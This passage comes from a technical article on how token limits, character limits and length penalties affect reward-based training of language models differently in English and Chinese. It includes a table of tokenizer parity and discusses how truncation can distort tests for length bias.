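Most of these methods come from mathematics, where a program can check whether an answer is correct. For open-ended chat, the developer would have to decide which responses are good enough to set the target. One reward cutoff for both languages would reintroduce the language offset, so a cutoff relative to the prompt's other responses is safer. ChatGLM's training does something similar by subtracting the reward of a reference response to the same prompt. This cancels an offset if both responses are in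 the same language, but doesn't change the reward gained from extra length.

### What a token limit does

Tokens are the right unit for controlling how much compute a model uses, and models' output limits are also in tokens. Converting a Chinese answer's length to English units would obscure how much compute it took to generate.

*LACONIC* (2026) shows that training can reliably meet a token budget. The method adjusts the penalty rate during training instead of fixing it in advance. In tests on a small reasoning model with budgets from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, the average response length quickly fell below the budget and then stayed near it.

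The same budget allows different amounts of content in the two languages. The table shows how much fits into 1,000 tokens.

| Text | Tokens per reference answer | Reference answers in 1,000 tokens | Characters in 1,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 375 | 2.7 | 4,000 |
| Chinese at parity 1.02 | 383 | 2.6 | about 1,300 |
| Chinese at parity 1.7 | 638 | 1.6 | about 780 |
| Chinese at parity 3.21 | 1,204 | 0.8 | about 415 |

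With a tokenizer like Qwen-3's, the limit allows almost the same amount of content in both languages. At a parity of 1.7, Chinese users get 41% less content than English users, and at 3.21 the reference answer doesn't fit. Multiplying the Chinese limit by the parity gives both languages the same room, but the developer pays for the additional tokens. A tokenizer with better parity would reduce that cost, but changing an existing model's tokenizer is much more work than raising the limit.

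A character limit instead lets a Chinese response say more than an English one before the penalty starts. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026), which trains a system to answer questions in one language from documents in another, gives full marks for length up to 3,500 characters and deducts 0.0001 for each character beyond that. Under this threshold, an English response could hold 2.3 times the content of the reference answer before losing marks, and a Chinese response could hold 7 times.

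Developers can use a token limit to control cost and a separate penalty to correct length bias, which is easier to justify than using one number for both. The limit should be high enough that ordinary answers rarely reach it in either language. Otherwise it acts as a further length penalty on the language with more tokens. In *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025), a response that exceeds the maximum length gets a reward of −1, lower than the reward for a wrong answer. *Magistral* instead reduces the reward gradually as a response approaches the limit. With a tokenizer that is inefficient for Chinese, both rules would penalize some Chinese answers but not English answers with the same content.

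A low token limit can also distort the test for length bias. Answers cut off at the limit are the longest in tokens, and a reward model will probably give them low scores. If the limit cuts off more answers in Chinese than in English, the correlation between reward and length will look weaker in Chinese, or even negative, although the bias is the same in both languages. Testers should count the cut-off answers in each language and repeat the analysis without them.
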